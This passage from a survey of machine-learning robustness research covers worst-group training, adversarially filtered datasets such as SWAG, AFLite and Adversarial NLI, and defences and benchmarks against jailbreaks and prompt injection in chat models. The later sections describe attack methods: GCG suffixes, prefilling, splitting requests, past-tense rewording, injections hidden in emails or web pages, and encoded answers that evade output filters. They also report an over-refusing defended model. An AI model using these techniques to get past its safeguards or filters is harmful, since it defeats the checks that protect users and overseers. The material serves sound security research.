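Raising worst-group accuracy can make other errors more common. On CelebA, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but precision, the share of a model's uses of a label that are correct, fell from 76.4% to 61.5% for the less precise of the two labels.

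### Larger pretrained models

Pre-training on more images can reduce the need for worst-group methods. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Worst-group accuracy was 51.2% after pre-training on 1.2 million labelled images, 69.9% after 14 million, and 82.7% after 3.6 billion Instagram images with hashtags. DFR added 29.2 points to the first model but only 4.8 to the third. More data did not always help, since CLIP's image encoder, pre-trained on 400 million captioned images, reached only 40.4%.

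The text results showed no similar pattern. On CivilComments, RoBERTa scored 63.1% and BERT 66.2%, although RoBERTa was trained on far more text. GPT-2 scored 14.7%, and DFR raised that to 51.9%. All three models are small by current standards.

Newer work on worst-group methods often uses the same networks and datasets. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests a new method with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and with BERT on CivilComments and MultiNLI. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example, and that large networks can overfit the minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues had already faced both problems.

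Spurious correlations still affect much larger language models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama models on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had a spurious feature. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one instruction-following task was 42.4% when 10% of the examples had the feature and 38.2% when 90% did. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell less, from 37.4% to 35.8%. Preference training does not use group labels, so these results leave open whether group DRO would prevent the loss in models of this size.

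## Adversarially collected and filtered data moved from text to images

Researchers can build a hard test set without altering any inputs by gathering ordinary sentences or photographs and keeping those that a model gets wrong. Language researchers developed two ways of doing this. In adversarial filtering, a program discards the examples that a model answers easily. In model-in-the-loop collection, people write new examples and test them on a model until it gives a wrong answer. Both methods are meant to remove annotation artefacts, the accidental clues that let a model guess the answer. Unlike group DRO, neither requires researchers to know in advance what the clues are.

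### SWAG and HellaSwag

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering to build a multiple-choice test of common sense. Each question gives the start of a video caption, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and four possible endings. The correct ending in this example is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys".

People who write wrong endings tend to leave clues in them, so the researchers had a language model write 1,023 candidates for each caption. They then repeated three steps:

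1. Split the questions at random into a large part and a small part.
2. Train a group of simple classifiers on the large part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the small part, replace wrong endings that the classifiers spot easily with candidates that they find more convincing.

The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length and word choice, and their accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowdworkers then removed endings that made no sense or were as good as the real one. A simple model that ignores most word order had scored 67.0% on SNLI, where guessing gives about 34%. It scored 29.0% on SWAG's 113,000 questions, where guessing gives 25%. The best model scored 59.2% on SWAG, and people scored 88%.

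Within months, BERT scored over 86% on SWAG. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT had learned little common sense. When the researchers removed the start of the caption and left only the four endings, BERT still scored 74.8%, down from 86.7%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%. BERT was mostly recognising the style of the machine-written wrong endings, which SWAG's simpler classifiers had failed to detect.

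Solving this took better candidate endings as well as a stronger filter. When BERT filtered SWAG's old endings, its accuracy never dropped below about 75%. With endings from GPT, an early OpenAI model that generated much better text, it fell below 30%. The new test, HellaSwag, therefore used GPT to generate endings and BERT to filter them, and added passages from the how-to site WikiHow. On its 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6% and BERT scored 47.3%.

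### AFLite

SWAG's method needs a supply of replacement answers, which a set of labelled photographs doesn't have. AFLite, a later version from an overlapping group of researchers, only deletes examples, so it works on any classification dataset. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on both text and images. It works as follows:

1. Train a strong model on a small share of the data, set that share aside, and use the model to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers.
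2. Split the remaining examples at random, train a simple linear classifier on one part, and record its predictions for the other. Do this 64 times.
3. Give each example i a predictability score, p(i) = correct predictions for i / all predictions for i.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round.
5. Repeat from step 2 until too few examples score above a threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

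For SNLI, the threshold was 0.75 and AFLite could delete up to 10,000 sentence pairs per round. For example, if a pair fell outside the training part in 58 of the 64 splits and the classifiers labelled it correctly in 52 of those 58, its score would be 0.90 and AFLite could delete it. AFLite deleted a pair that contrasts "The dog is catching a treat" with "The cat is not catching a treat", where "not" signals the contradiction. It kept a pair that requires the reader to recognize that people throwing tomatoes at each other are having a food fight.

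For ImageNet, the strong model was an EfficientNet-B7 trained on 20% of the images. AFLite kept 40% of the dataset, including unusual views such as a butterfly's cocoon and chickadees in odd poses. The last column of the table gives results for models trained and tested on filtered data.

| Data | Model | Full data | Random subset | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
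| SNLI | RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| SNLI | people | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 78.8% | 63.5% |

The random subsets have as many training examples as the filtered ones, so they show how much of each drop comes from having less data. For EfficientNet-B7, the smaller training set accounts for 5.6 of the 20.9 points. Filtering therefore made photographs harder to classify, as it had sentence pairs. But people also lost 10 points on the filtered SNLI, so AFLite removed some examples that were easy for reasons other than spurious cues. Le Bras and colleagues give no human score for the filtered photographs, so it is hard to tell how many are difficult and how many have doubtful labels.

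Filtered training data was less useful for images than for text. In one part of McCoy and colleagues' challenge set on word overlap, the second sentence repeats a stretch of the first but does not follow from it. RoBERTa scored 28.2% there after training on all of SNLI, 19.6% after training on a random third, and 46.3% after training on a filtered third. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the corresponding image test, ImageNet-A, which consists of 7,500 photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. EfficientNet-B7 scored 20.6% on it after training on all of ImageNet, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 10.4% after training on a filtered 40%. Filtering beat random selection but recovered little of the accuracy lost by training on fewer images.

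Le Bras and colleagues attribute the difference partly to pre-training. Unlike RoBERTa, the EfficientNet was trained from scratch and had to learn 1,000 classes from the reduced set. If they are right, the gap reflects the image models of 2020 more than any lasting difference between images and text. Even for text, Li and colleagues warn in their survey of out-of-distribution tests that training on filtered data lowers accuracy on ordinary examples and sometimes on unfamiliar ones. They recommend using filtered sets for testing instead.

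### People as adversaries

Filtering can only select from existing examples, but in *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write new ones. Each writer received a short passage and a label, such as "definitely correct", and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. After each attempt, the writer saw the model's probabilities and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. For a passage about the assassination of a journalist, one writer wrote that another individual "laid waste to" him, and the model did not classify the statement as definitely correct.

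At least two other people checked each statement that had fooled the model, with a third to settle disagreements. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new data and began another round. Writers tried to fool BERT in the first round. In the second and third, a program picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each attempt. The later models were harder to fool, with verified errors falling from 18% of all statements in the first round to 8% and 9% in the next two.

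The finished dataset has 162,865 training examples and 3,200 test examples. Every test example had fooled the model used in its round. These are the results for models trained on the dataset together with SNLI and two other datasets. Random guessing would give 33% accuracy.

| Model | SNLI | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
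| XLNet | 91.8% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| RoBERTa, without the passage | 71.4% | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

The last row shows that the passage added little to RoBERTa's accuracy in rounds 2 and 3, at most 2.6 points over its accuracy without the passage. Training on the new data still helped, since RoBERTa had scored only 25.4% and 22.1% on those rounds when trained on SNLI and MultiNLI alone. Adding the new data did not change its accuracy on SNLI.

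*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public website. It opened with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. Visitors tried to fool a live model, other people checked the results, and the organisers planned to replace the model as better ones appeared. For hate speech, the organisers hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers. *Dynatask* (2022) opened the platform to any task a researcher wanted to set up.

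In 2021, two groups applied the method to images by collecting questions about photographs. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues) asked people to write a question about each picture that a leading model would answer wrongly. *Adversarial VQA* (Li, Lei and colleagues) collected its questions over several rounds, as Adversarial NLI had done. Both papers found that strong models did far worse on the new questions than on the standard set. The transfer was direct, since Douwe Kiela worked on Adversarial NLI, Dynabench and the first of these two datasets. It was also easy, because people still wrote text. A person can invent a sentence to fool a model in a minute or two, but would have to find or take a photograph.

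### Whether the tests are fair

Bowman and Dahl (2021) objected in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that such tests reward models for being "different without being better". Suppose a reference model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and those 20 become the test. A second model also gets 20 of the 100 wrong but shares only five of those mistakes with the reference model, so it scores 75% on the test. A third gets only ten of the 100 wrong, but all ten are in the test, so it scores 50%. It ranks below the second model despite making half as many mistakes. The test also omits every skill that the reference model already has, so a new model could lose one of those skills without its score falling.

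Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) checked this with 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each in turn as the strong model in AFLite to filter the test portions of four datasets, then ranked all 18 on the remaining examples. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the 
test examples were filtered using its own pretrained version, and none rose.

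The ranking of the other models also changed with the filter, but this is weaker evidence of unfairness because chance alone will reorder 18 models that all score within a few points of each other and close to guessing. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa.

The results for Adversarial NLI suggest the same thing. RoBERTa beats XLNet by 6 points on the round written to fool BERT, but trails it by 2 and 4 points on the two rounds written to fool RoBERTa. When Phang and colleagues tested models that had not trained on Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa scored well below chance on those two rounds, while most other models scored about at chance. They caution that the human writers had tried to fool only two of the 18 models tested, too few for a firm conclusion.

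HellaSwag is a counterexample, because BERT-Large was the filter and still scored highest, at 47.3%, ahead of GPT at 41.7%. One possible reason is that the filter chose only the wrong answers, while AFLite and Adversarial NLI select whole questions. Another is that BERT-Large was much stronger than most of its rivals, so a handicap might not have changed its rank.

Defenders of the method have two remedies. One, suggested by Nie and colleagues, is to put a more varied group of models in the loop, as Dynabench did when it used two architectures for its fourth round of inference questions. The other is to collect another round against any new model that benefits from avoiding the old one's mistakes. Kiela and colleagues add that the worst case matters more than the average for systems that people will rely on. That is a good reason to use these tests to find faults, but a weaker reason to rank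 models with them, because a fixed test set, unlike an attack, does not adapt to the model being tested. Bowman and Dahl suggest adaptive competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid questions that each system gets wrong.

The labels are a second problem, which varied opponents would not solve. Five people had labelled each test example in SNLI and MultiNLI, and Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters kept more of the examples on which those people disagreed. Some of these examples may be difficult, and others ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Checking by hand appears to help. An expert who read 500 examples from each round of Adversarial NLI found that only 3% to 4% were ambiguous or had a debatable label.

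### Earlier work on biased image datasets

Vision researchers had been studying accidental clues in their own data since at least 2011, when Torralba and Efros published *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, seven years before SWAG. In the first large set of questions about pictures, from 2015, "2" was the right answer to 39% of questions beginning "how many", so a model could answer many questions correctly without using the picture. Goyal and colleagues responded by collecting pairs of similar pictures with different answers to the same question, a design close to the contrast sets that language researchers proposed in 2020. RESOUND (2018) and REPAIR (2019) also selected or reweighted vision data to reduce bias before Le Bras and colleagues tested AFLite on ImageNet.

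ImageNet-A also appeared seven months before that test and three months before Adversarial NLI. Vision researchers had already long been collecting pictures that a model gets wrong. SWAG was built from video captions and mentions artefacts in image datasets as a known problem. Language research supplied the iterative filter and the organised rounds of human opponents, but researchers in both fields worried about biased data.

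### How long the tests stay hard

Most of these sets soon stopped separating the leading models, SWAG within a few months. On HellaSwag, OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4 in 2023, within half a point of the human score, which leaves almost no room to distinguish the much stronger models of 2026. On ImageNet-A, CLIP's reported accuracy was 77.1% in 2021, a year after EfficientNet-B7's 20.6%. CLIP was trained on web images and captions, and there was no particular reason to expect it to share the ResNet-50's mistakes, so part of that jump may be the advantage that Bowman and Dahl describe.

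Adversarial NLI stayed difficult for longer. GPT-3 scored barely above chance in 2020 with only a few examples to learn from, and a year later most of Phang and colleagues' models still did no better on the last two rounds. Nie and colleagues expected that models would eventually master those rounds too, and planned to collect new ones. Collecting new rounds takes longer as models improve. Writers needed an average of 199 seconds to produce a verified error in the first round and 355 in the second.

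## Defences and attack tests for chat models

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the model gives the wrong label, whereas a jailbreak succeeds when a chat model gives a harmful answer. Since 2023, researchers have tried most of the defences from computer vision against jailbreaks, including input filters, preprocessing and adversarial training. But with chat models they could not limit the attacker's changes, check outputs against a correct answer, or rely on automatic attacks to find a model's weaknesses, as image researchers had done.

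### From a wrong label to a harmful answer

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, compare earlier robustness research with research on large language models:

| | Earlier research | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | clear, such as the right label | robustness mixed with what a model ought to say |
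| Automatic attacks | generally reliable | weak so far |
| Test data | standardised | several ideas of harm combined |
| Access to the model | usually full | often only through a company's interface |
| Limit on changes | a norm ball, practical but incomplete | none |
| Test procedure | standardised | different in each paper |

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) independently reached much the same conclusions in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They attribute the loss of the norm ball to a difference in what attackers of image classifiers and chat models want. The correct label of a picture depends on the picture, so an attacker who replaces a cat with a dog and gets the answer "dog" has achieved nothing. Image researchers therefore kept changes small enough for the original label to stay correct. A harmful answer from a chat model is harmful whatever the prompt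 was, so researchers have no reason to exclude any prompt.

The attacker doesn't need to hide the changes either, because nobody checks a prompt before the model receives it. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead. They set the limit at 513,000 model evaluations, the number used in the original experiments with the suffix attack GCG. They estimated that existing attacks on chat models need 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image models.

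Raising ε can only help the attacker, because the larger norm ball contains the smaller one. Lengthening the suffix may instead make an attack less successful if the computing budget stays fixed, because there are more combinations to search. In one of Jain and colleagues' tests, which also penalised unnatural text, attacks succeeded 34% of the time with 5-token suffixes, 52% with 10 tokens and 32% with 20.

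Successful attacks on chat models are also harder to recognise. A program can check an attack on a classifier by comparing two labels, but a chat model may refuse, agree and then give useless information, or refuse and then help anyway. If an attacker asks it to repeat harmful text that the attacker supplied, the output is harmful but the attacker learns nothing new. Rando and colleagues add that people without expert knowledge struggle to judge whether dangerous technical instructions would work.

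Automatic attacks became less reliable with chat models because text is discrete and no formula defines harmfulness. GCG raises the probability that an answer starts with a phrase of agreement, on the assumption that a harmful answer will follow. Schwinn and colleagues report that such attacks often fail even on undefended chat models, and that skilled people outperform them. This unreliability also rules out a simple check that researchers use on image attacks. With no limit on ε, an image attack can replace the whole picture, so it must be faulty if it still fails, whereas an unlimited attack on a chat model may fail merely because the search is poor.

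Rando and colleagues say that an attacker can often split a harmful request into questions that look harmless on their own. This is their answer to the view that preventing jailbreaks is easier than making a classifier robust, because certain content should never appear, whereas a classifier has to decide when each label is right.

### Filters and preprocessing

Jain and colleagues tried simple versions of the main image defences against GCG. Their filter uses perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a prompt of n tokens,

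log perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A perplexity filter blocks prompts that are too improbable under a language model. A gibberish suffix raises a prompt's perplexity sharply. The filter's threshold is the highest perplexity among a collection of harmful requests without suffixes, so it blocks strange text and leaves plainly worded harmful requests to the chat model. A stricter version checks ten tokens at a time, so a long, fluent prompt can't hide a short strange passage.

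Across five chat models, the perplexity filters let through at most 1% of GCG's prompts. Jain and colleagues then changed GCG to search for suffixes that had low perplexity and still got past the model's safeguards. Nearly all the new prompts passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the stricter one, and giving perplexity more weight made the attack useless. In vision, they would have expected an attack to achieve both aims quickly.

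The filters also blocked harmless requests. The basic version blocked an average of 6% of ordinary instructions and the stricter one 9%, with rates ranging from 2% to 16% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues considered that too many for a filter used alone, and suggested sending suspicious prompts to another defence instead of rejecting them.

Some image defences encode and decode a picture before classifying it, in the hope of losing the attacker's changes. The text equivalent is to have another language model paraphrase the prompt. Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT for this, and measured how often three models gave harmful answers:

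| Model | No attack | GCG | GCG, then paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed almost the whole effect of the attack on Vicuna and Guanaco. Alpaca answered nearly every harmful request anyway, and its small improvement came from ChatGPT sometimes refusing to paraphrase. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by roughly 10% to 15%. An attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model could get past the defence. Jain and colleagues confirmed this by replacing ChatGPT with an open model and finding an input that made the model reproduce an attack string exactly.

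They also tried splitting tokens at random, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". This cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. However, Vicuna's rate of harmful answers when there was no attack rose from 6% to 11%, apparently because its safety training had covered only text split in the usual way. SmoothLLM later applied a similar idea to characters.

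Adversarial training, the strongest defence in vision, did worst of the defences Jain and colleagues tested on chat models. Finding one adversarial suffix with the GCG attack could take hours, so they mixed harmful prompts written by people into the training data instead. GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time. When they also trained the model away from harmful answers, it began repeating the same token in reply to almost everything. They concluded that filters and preprocessing might be more useful for text than for images, but only if attacks on text stayed weak.

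### Training on perturbed embeddings

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) got adversarial training to work on a chat model by running a shortened GCG search during training. Their method, R2D2, made GCG succeed much less often but needed an enormous amount of computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced the search for real tokens with small changes to the prompt's token embeddings, as language researchers had done with BERT.

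The BERT methods had looked for any perturbation that raised the loss. Here the perturbation has a specific target. Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a refusal y, and training works as follows:

1. In ten gradient steps, find the perturbation δ that makes ŷ most probable, keeping the change to each token's embedding within a norm ball.
2. Update the model so that, given x + δ, the refusal becomes more probable and the harmful answer less so.
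3. Train on ordinary conversations in the same update, to keep the model useful.

The loss has one term for each of these aims:

L = −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(yᵤ | xᵤ)

where xᵤ and yᵤ are an ordinary request and its answer. Without the last term, a model could reduce its loss by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues call this method CAT. A variant, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations because its loss limits how far the model can drift from the original.

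They counted every forward and backward pass through the model:

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to compute one attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes for the whole training | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update | 1,568 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

CAPO used 299 times fewer passes than R2D2, and CAT used about 700 times fewer than R2D2. Each of their attacks took 128.5 times fewer passes, and the rest of the reduction came from smaller batches and fewer updates.

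Training BERT on small embedding perturbations had not reliably protected it against changes to words, so Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models with attacks on text. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm and PAIR uses another language model, and both write more varied jailbreaks than GCG. The table gives each attack's success rate, followed by the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

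| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini | original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
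| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Training with embedding perturbations protected the models against attacks in real text, and the perturbations were essential, since the same fine-tuning without them changed GCG's success rate by at most 2.5 points. CAT was least reliable against PAIR. It barely reduced PAIR's success rate on Mistral and did not reduce it at all on Phi-3-Mini. The results are rough because the tests used only 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests, so each request counts for 2.5 points. The paper gives two figures for PAIR against R2D2, 60% in its table and 40% in its text.

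Researchers had missed R2D2's low score on harmless requests because of how they tested usefulness. Chat models normally receive input in a chat template, a fixed format that marks who is speaking. Standard knowledge tests such as MMLU usually omit the template, so a model can score well on them even if it refuses most requests in conversation. With the template, R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Most of the harmful requests in its training data were commands, and it had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased that way. Polite wording also made it more likely to answer harmful requests.

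CAT's advantage over R2D2 was much smaller on a larger test. When Xhonneux and colleagues gave the models 5,700 MMLU questions with the chat template, the R2D2 model refused 308 and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217. The original Zephyr refused none.

Researchers are still developing the method. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives the same reason for using it, that searching for strong jailbreak prompts during training takes too much computation.

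### Training on perturbed activations

The perturbation can also be applied deeper in the network, to the activations, which are the numbers that layers pass to one another. Later layers tend to represent more abstract features than the embeddings do. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) suspected that ordinary fine-tuning suppresses a harmful ability without removing it. They hoped that attacking the activations during training would reach the parts of the network responsible for that ability.

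Their attacker uses PGD to change the activations at four layers, each within its own L2 ball, so that the harmful answer becomes more probable. It changes only the positions that belong to the prompt. The developer then trains the model to refuse despite those changes. Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with perturbed embeddings and with ordinary refusal training, which uses the same pairs of harmful and harmless answers but no attack. These are their results for Llama-3-8B:

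| Training | Direct request | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.6% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 100% |
| Refusal training | 0% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 100% |
| With both perturbations | 0% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 99.8% |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's own answer. Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement against prefilling and GCG, but it made the model slightly more vulnerable to PAIR. Adding the perturbations lowered the success rates of all three attacks, but also reduced MMLU accuracy from 63.9% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues did not train a Llama-3 model with perturbed embeddings alone, so their results cannot isolate the effect of perturbing the activations.

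On Llama-2, the combined method took nine times as many passes as refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The gap in GPU hours was smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as many as the combined method. R2D2 also seemed to reduce usefulness far less in this experiment than in the one by Xhonneux and colleagues. The Llama-2 model trained with R2D2 answered 93.8% of harmless requests, compared with 42.5% for the Zephyr model that Xhonneux and colleagues tested. The two experiments used different models and requests, so neither figure is a general measure of how R2D2 affects usefulness.

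Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to break their best Llama-3 model by hand. It was relatively difficult, but they found prompts that worked.

### Shared tests without a shared judge

In early 2024, jailbreak research had no counterpart to RobustBench, the leaderboard for image defences. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers, with little overlap in the attacks compared. They also found that varying the number of tokens a model could generate before a program checked its answer changed measured attack success rates by up to 30%.

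HarmBench fixed the length of model responses at 512 tokens and supplied a common set of 510 harmful behaviours, covering subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and copyright. Researchers may not tune attacks or defences on the 410 behaviours reserved for testing. Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to compare 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. No attack or defence worked well in every case, and larger models were not more robust.

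For N attack prompts x₁ to x_N aimed at a behaviour y, the success rate is

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer and c is 1 if the answer carries out the behaviour and 0 otherwise. RobustBench calculates its scores in much the same way, but there c only has to compare two labels. In HarmBench, c is usually another language model acting as judge. Copyright is an exception, because a program can check for copied passages directly.

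Mazeika and colleagues tested judges on difficult cases, including answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful text unrelated to the request. Many judges from earlier papers failed, so the team trained its own judge for HarmBench. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes this judge as agreeing with people about as well as GPT-4 does.

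*JailbreakBench* (2024) is more directly connected to vision. Five of RobustBench's eight authors also worked on it, including Francesco Croce and Maksym Andriushchenko. Like RobustBench, it keeps a public leaderboard, and it archives the attack prompts so others can reproduce the results. RobustBench excludes some kinds of defence, while JailbreakBench accepts any defence and any attack, including adaptive attacks. This is sensible when no standard attack is strong enough to serve as AutoAttack does in vision, but it makes a high leaderboard position weaker evidence of robustness.

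The scores would still have problems even with a better judge. Rando and colleagues point out that judges can be attacked, and that a defence may contain a filter resembling the judge. Such a defence blocks the answers that the judge would count as harmful, so it gets a nearly perfect score even if both miss other harmful answers. Schwinn and colleagues add that many judges are commercial models, which their owners may change between one paper and the next. They also object to including copyright in an overall robustness score, because some developers never trained their models to avoid copying.

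The judges' errors can be large. Sheshadri and colleagues used a judge designed to avoid counting failed attacks as successes. After reading some of the answers, they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successful had failed. Xhonneux and colleagues found the opposite error in HarmBench's judge, which had marked several harmful answers as safe.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

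In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each. Some of the defences are against jailbreaks and others are against prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI system will read while working for someone else.

All their automatic attacks repeat the same cycle of proposing prompts, scoring the results and using the scores to propose better ones. One version relies on gradients, another trains a language model to write the prompts by reinforcement learning, and a third uses a genetic algorithm with a language model suggesting the changes. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences. These are results for half of the twelve, with the success rate on a fixed set of attacks where Nasr and colleagues give one:

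| Defence | Method | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the trusted parts of the prompt | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after outside text | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on example attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | changes how the model represents harmful content | – | 100% |
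| PIGuard | filters inputs with a classifier | – | 71% |
| MELON | runs the system twice and compares its actions | – | 76% |

The success rate of attacks on MELON rose to 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Three other filters failed more than 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by the automated judge can't explain these rates.

The results also weaken Jain and colleagues' hope that filters would work better for text than for images. They had hoped so because it was hard to find a suffix that was both effective and fluent. But language models write fluent attacks, and many of the prompts that passed the filters showed no obvious sign of harm. Nasr and colleagues did not test the perplexity filter itself.

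Nasr and colleagues also did not test CAT or the activation-based method, so it is still unclear how well those would hold up. In vision, adversarial training worked only when developers computed new attacks throughout training, and Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of Circuit Breakers and MetaSecAlign partly to their use of attacks prepared in advance. CAT computes new attacks throughout training. It also withstood one earlier adaptive jailbreak method, which succeeded on every request to the original Phi-3-Mini and on none to the CAT version. However, Nasr and colleagues put much more effort into fitting each attack to its defence.

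They kept each original paper's test wherever possible, so their percentages cannot be used to rank the defences. They also set no tight limit on computation, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. On one subset of tests, the genetic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together succeeded every time. Automatic attacks were therefore still missing weaknesses that people could find, although this compares one program with the combined attempts of a large group.

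Developers' own tests often fall short of this standard. Nasr and colleagues cite 2025 evaluations by Meta's Llama team and by xAI among those that reuse fixed sets of known attacks. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, measures what it calls the Resilience Gap by testing systems with and without a jailbreak. This resembles the gap between clean and robust accuracy in vision. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that choices in the test procedure could still influence the results, which makes it hard to tell whether a better result comes from a more robust system or a more favourable test.

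### Old mistakes and system-level defences

Schwinn and colleagues argue that research on chat models risks repeating vision's cycle of defences that look strong until somebody tests them properly. In vision, outsiders broke more than 50 published defences. Schwinn and colleagues expected few people to attempt similar work on language models because it takes so much computing and human effort, so flawed defences might survive unchallenged. Within months, Nasr and colleagues had broken twelve language model defences. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, however, so the expectation may still be right for groups without those companies' resources.

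Several of the critics have worked with each other or helped develop the defences they discuss. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both Rando and colleagues' paper and the test of twelve defences, and Leo Schwinn helped develop CAT. The agreement between their papers is therefore weaker evidence for their argument than the published failures are.

Both position papers recommend returning to smaller problems with clear answers. Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input. An attack succeeds if it extracts the key, so a program can check the result without a judge. Researchers would also know that a successful input exists, so they could tell a weak attack from a robust model. This test has the same limitation as the norm ball, since a model that protects the key may still fail against real jailbreaks. Schwinn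 and colleagues acknowledge this and note that people found simple jailbreaks, such as putting a request in the past tense, that automatic attacks had missed.

The main argument against the comparison with vision is that companies deploy chat models with other safeguards. They can check incoming prompts, check answers before showing them, and watch for users who make many suspicious attempts. After a successful attack, a chat model's answer contains harmful content that a second model can look for, whereas an image classifier outputs only a label, which doesn't show whether an attack has taken place. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this as a new opportunity and cite strong results from classifiers that check both inputs and outputs.

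Nasr and colleagues' results leave open whether such systems work. The four filters in their experiments were meant to detect prompt injections, and the attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which a company could keep secret. Nasr and colleagues did get past combinations of several filters, but they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. A jailbroken model can also evade an output filter by encoding its answer so that the filter doesn't recognise it.

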